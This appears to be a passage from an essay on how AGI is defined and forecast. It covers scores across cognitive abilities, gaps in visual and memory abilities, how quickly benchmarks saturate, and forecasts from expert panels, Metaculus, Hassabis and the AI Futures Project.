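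Other definitions leave less room for this. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. The paper divides these abilities into ten areas, based on a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. Each area is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. Marcus is a co-author.

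| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's 4 points for vision came from recognising and generating images. It scored zero on visual reasoning, which includes rotating shapes mentally, and zero on spatial scanning, such as solving a maze. It received full marks for mathematics, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

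Its full marks for reading are less conclusive than they look. One of the sample reading comprehension questions asks for a battery's warranty period, which a system can find in a single sentence. A system could do well on such questions and still be unable to apply a footnote on page 14 to a question about page 212.

Of the 43 points GPT-5 was missing, vision accounts for 6, visual working memory for 3, and storing long-term memories, which includes learning from experience, for 10. A system with GPT-5's vision score and full marks elsewhere would total 94, so poor vision alone could keep a system from being AGI under this definition. But long-term memory storage was the larger gap, and Hendrycks and colleagues call it "perhaps the most significant bottleneck".

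If a system needs every ability, AGI arrives only with the last of them:

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, t₁₀),

where tᵢ is the date when ability i reaches the required level. The total score is therefore a poor guide to timing. It rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 more months, until early 2029, and extrapolating the score for vision gives about the same date. But the score for storing memories did not rise at all, so the same method gives no date for it, and therefore none for AGI. Two measurements are too few for a forecast anyway, and both models are now old.

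*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is a plain average, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would be zero for GPT-5 because it scored zero for storing memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several kinds of definition, concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail this definition because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities.

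The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A system with poor vision could meet this definition only if no such occupation depended on sight for more than a tenth of its tasks. Radiologists, architects and satellite image analysts clearly depend on it for more than that. A footnote in the same post words the definition differently, as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sets a higher standard for each task but covers fewer tasks, so a system that couldn't read X-rays might still qualify.

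Metaculus, a website where people make and compare forecasts, has an easier and a harder question about AGI. The easier one requires a single system to pass several tests that a typical college-educated person could complete, including a type of Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria for the harder one, in which the judges' test lasts two hours and participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. A judge who knew the research on vision could send a picture of tangled ropes and ask how many loops it contains. The judge might then identify the system because it answered wrongly or took fifteen minutes to reply.

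### Whether tools can replace sight

A system that can write a program to count cups does not have to count them itself. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide weaknesses. Their examples are about memory, such as using a huge context window to make up for an inability to learn, but the same objection applies to vision. But if general intelligence is defined by the work a system can do, only whether it gets the job done at an acceptable cost matters.

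Cost can be an obstacle. On ActiveVision, people took about 34 seconds per question, while the models with tools cost between $2.74 and $7.63 per question. At that speed, a person would answer about 106 questions in an hour, and the cheapest model would cost about $290 for the same number. To meet the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the cost of human labour, it would have to replace someone whose work costs at least $58 an hour. Even the best system answered only about half of the questions correctly. These are test questions rather than anyone's job, and prices may fall, but a workaround can solve a task and still be too expensive to meet the definition.

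AI research requires little sight, since it consists largely of reading papers, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. People look at a graph to see whether a model is still improving, but a program can read the same numbers directly. A system could become very good at AI research while still being unable to follow a tangled rope in a photograph. Sight would matter more for some projects, such as judging the output of an image generator.

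If automated researchers arrived before today's visual failures were fixed, they could work on fixing them. The failures would then be a poor guide to how long AGI will take, because the pace of research would have changed. How much automated researchers could help depends on the cause of the failures. They could test new image encoders and training methods quickly. But they would have trouble checking the results on ordinary photographs, because no program can supply the right answers and the researchers might share the weakness they were trying to fix.

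### Which abilities are missing

The premise that present systems lack comprehension covers several abilities and is true of only some. Systems can now follow ordinary developments in a short story and the main events of a novel, but they still fall short at counting and at judging how far an object has turned. Nobody appears to have published measurements that show whether they can name objects in unusual poses.

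If a definition of AGI requires every ability on a list, failing at one of them rules a system out. A longer list also tends to mean a later date. If each of seven abilities had an independent 80% chance of reaching the human level by a certain year, the chance that all seven would reach it by then would be 21% (0.8⁷). In practice, the same advances often improve several abilities together, which would bring the figure closer to 80%.

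A visual weakness can also look like a weakness in reasoning. ARC-AGI, a test from 2019, presents puzzles as grids of coloured squares, and many people have treated it as a measure of flexible reasoning. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo told Science News that it may only measure how well models recognise images, since earlier language models solved similar puzzles accurately when they received the grids as text. If he is right, anyone who took the low scores as evidence of poor reasoning was waiting for better reasoning when the models needed better image recognition.

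### How long the tests have lasted

Predictions that existing methods would not be enough have a poor record, at least for text. Machines came close to the human score on the Winograd test only a year after the company sponsoring the test's prize withdrew the prize. The table shows how long machines took to reach or approach the human score on several tests of language and vision.

| Test | Launched | First score at or near the human level | Years between |
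|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet challenge (labelling photographs) | 2010 | 2015 | 5 |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | 2019 | 8 |
| SQuAD | 2016 | January 2018 | Under 2 |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | By 2022 | 3 or less |
| SuperGLUE (a collection of language tests) | 2019 | January 2021 | Under 2 |
| Pairs of pictures that CLIP confused | 2024 | Largely saturated by 2026 | About 2 |
| Turned objects on a blank background | 2024 | 2024 | 0 |
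| BabyVision, KidVis, HumanSightBench and ActiveVision | 2026 | None published | Unknown |

Matching the human score often meant less than it seemed to. SQuAD's human score came from hurried crowdworkers, and ImageNet's best-known one came mostly from Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 of the pictures. Systems also reached some of these scores partly by using shortcuts.

The shorter lifetimes of recent tests are not good evidence that progress has sped up. Designers can see what current models do and build a test just beyond it, so models may pass the test quickly because they were already close at launch. A test from 2026 also cannot yet have lasted eight years, so averaging only the tests that models have already passed leaves out the ones that will last longest. Statisticians call this problem censoring.

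KidVis shows how little a short record of scores can establish. GPT-5 scored 27 points higher on it than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 15 months earlier. Another gain of that size over the next 15 months would have brought OpenAI's models almost level with the children by November 2026. A KidVis score for GPT-6 Astra would test this, but none appears to have been published. Astra's progress on HumanSightBench was uneven, and extending its average score in a straight line would give far too high a forecast for counting.

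The claim that present methods will fail also depends on what counts as a present method, which is unclear. The systems that scored 90% on the Winograd test were transformers, which did not exist when Levesque proposed the test. Chain of thought and tools were later added to existing networks. If every addition counts as a new method, the claim is almost impossible to refute, but if none does, the claim has already proved wrong for much of reading.

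### Why new tests keep finding failures

Whenever machines beat a test, researchers soon devise another of the same kind that the machines fail. Sceptics can point this out in reply, but it would be true of almost any system that still makes mistakes.

Suppose a designer wants a benchmark of 500 questions that a model gets wrong. If the model's error rate is e, the designer has to try about 500/e questions. That is 10,000 questions if the error rate is 1 in 20, and a million if it is 1 in 2,000. A program can easily generate a million questions. The model starts at zero on both benchmarks, even though its error rate is a hundred times lower in the second case. Readers could see this progress from the number of questions the designer tried, but benchmark papers do not always report that number.

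People would also do badly on a test made from their own mistakes. When three objects moved around in Drożdż and Heilbron's stories, people under time pressure were much less accurate than models.

People scored about 85 points higher on ActiveVision than the best model working without tools. Its designers chose tasks they expected to be difficult for models, but a gap that large on tasks people find easy shows that the models lack something people have. Models also often do well on one test and poorly on a similar one. They largely mastered the pairs of pictures that had confused CLIP, then failed ActiveVision. A person who can follow a line in one drawing can usually do so in the next, and a general system would need the same consistency.

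These gaps are good evidence that AGI has not arrived, but weak evidence about when it will. In 2017, systems that did well on SQuAD failed when one sentence was added to the passage, but a few years later models could follow whole novels.

### Researchers who expect to need something new

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, rejects the idea that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling them "not a viable path". In talks, he has compared the text that a model trains on with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, the child's brain has received

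16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

through the eyes. This is about as much data as the text that trains a large language model, which would take a person many thousands of years to read.

The comparison shows how much children could learn without words. But the number of bytes greatly overstates how much there is to learn from what a child sees, because it barely changes from one moment to the next. Blind children learn to reason without any visual input. LeCun would rather train systems to predict how the world will change, so that they learn what objects do as well as how people describe them.

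Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, makes a related case for what she calls spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. Hendrycks and colleagues list remembering one's way around a place among the abilities AGI needs and describe it as a core goal of her company, World Labs. The poor results on rotated objects and combined views support her account of what is missing, but they do not show that spatial intelligence requires a new kind of system. Fu and colleagues taught a small vision-language model to track positions across several pictures, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved most of the 3D tasks in *SpaceAct*.

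Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI is about a decade away. His reasons are the closest of any forecaster's to the old argument. He said AI agents were not multimodal enough, meaning they handled images and other inputs besides text poorly. He also listed continual learning and operating a computer among their shortcomings, so by his account better vision alone would not be enough.

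Marcus's current objection goes beyond comprehension. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro respond to a *Nature* essay claiming that AGI already exists. They argue that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. A system could pass every visual test described here and still not convince them that it is AGI.

### Current forecasts and the reasons for them

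Forecasters' dates differ partly because they are predicting different things. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both.

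| Forecaster | What they are predicting | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050; 25% by 2039; 75% by 2065 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 | The same |
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | The easier Metaculus question | Median August 2028 | None |
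| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | The harder Metaculus question | Median October 2032 | None |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None reported |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Presumably the same |

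The experts and superforecasters belong to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the condition in the table will be met, so the median of 2050 implies a chance of about 40% (0.8 × 0.5) that the panel will agree by then that AGI exists. This estimate is rough because it multiplies medians from different questions. The panelists' forecasts also vary widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

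The panel may be too cautious. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, a non-profit that measures this, had already listed a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and found that most had been too slow, especially those of superforecasters and the public. He had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has a stake in the result, although he also judged his own forecasts too slow. People who underestimate progress in software may still be right about occupations that depend on sight.

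The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because models were completing longer software tasks. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, and the dates became only slightly earlier. The much larger change in November came mainly from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

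METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check these estimates properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this drawback in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details could help other developers speed up. By his account, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

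Others are more cautious. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research. He cites OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can grade, and so leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

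This dispute is mostly about research and programming. The AI Futures Project's methods extrapolate programmers' productivity, the share of work that AI automates, scores on a general index of capabilities, and judgement in choosing experiments. None of them measures reading or vision directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's June summary gives no reasons for the panel's dates, so it does not show whether comprehension or vision affected them.

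Hassabis thinks AI still lacks continual learning, memory, better reasoning and consistency, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Memory overlaps with comprehension, since the article's examples include losing track of information in a long conversation. He does not list vision, though his definition of AGI seems to require it.

Models' trouble with counting is therefore a weak objection to a forecast of automated AI research, which may require little vision. It is a much stronger objection to the prediction that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028, because that work includes reading scans and engineering drawings. That prediction depends on large improvements in vision within about a year, whether from better models, cheaper and more reliable tools, or automated researchers.
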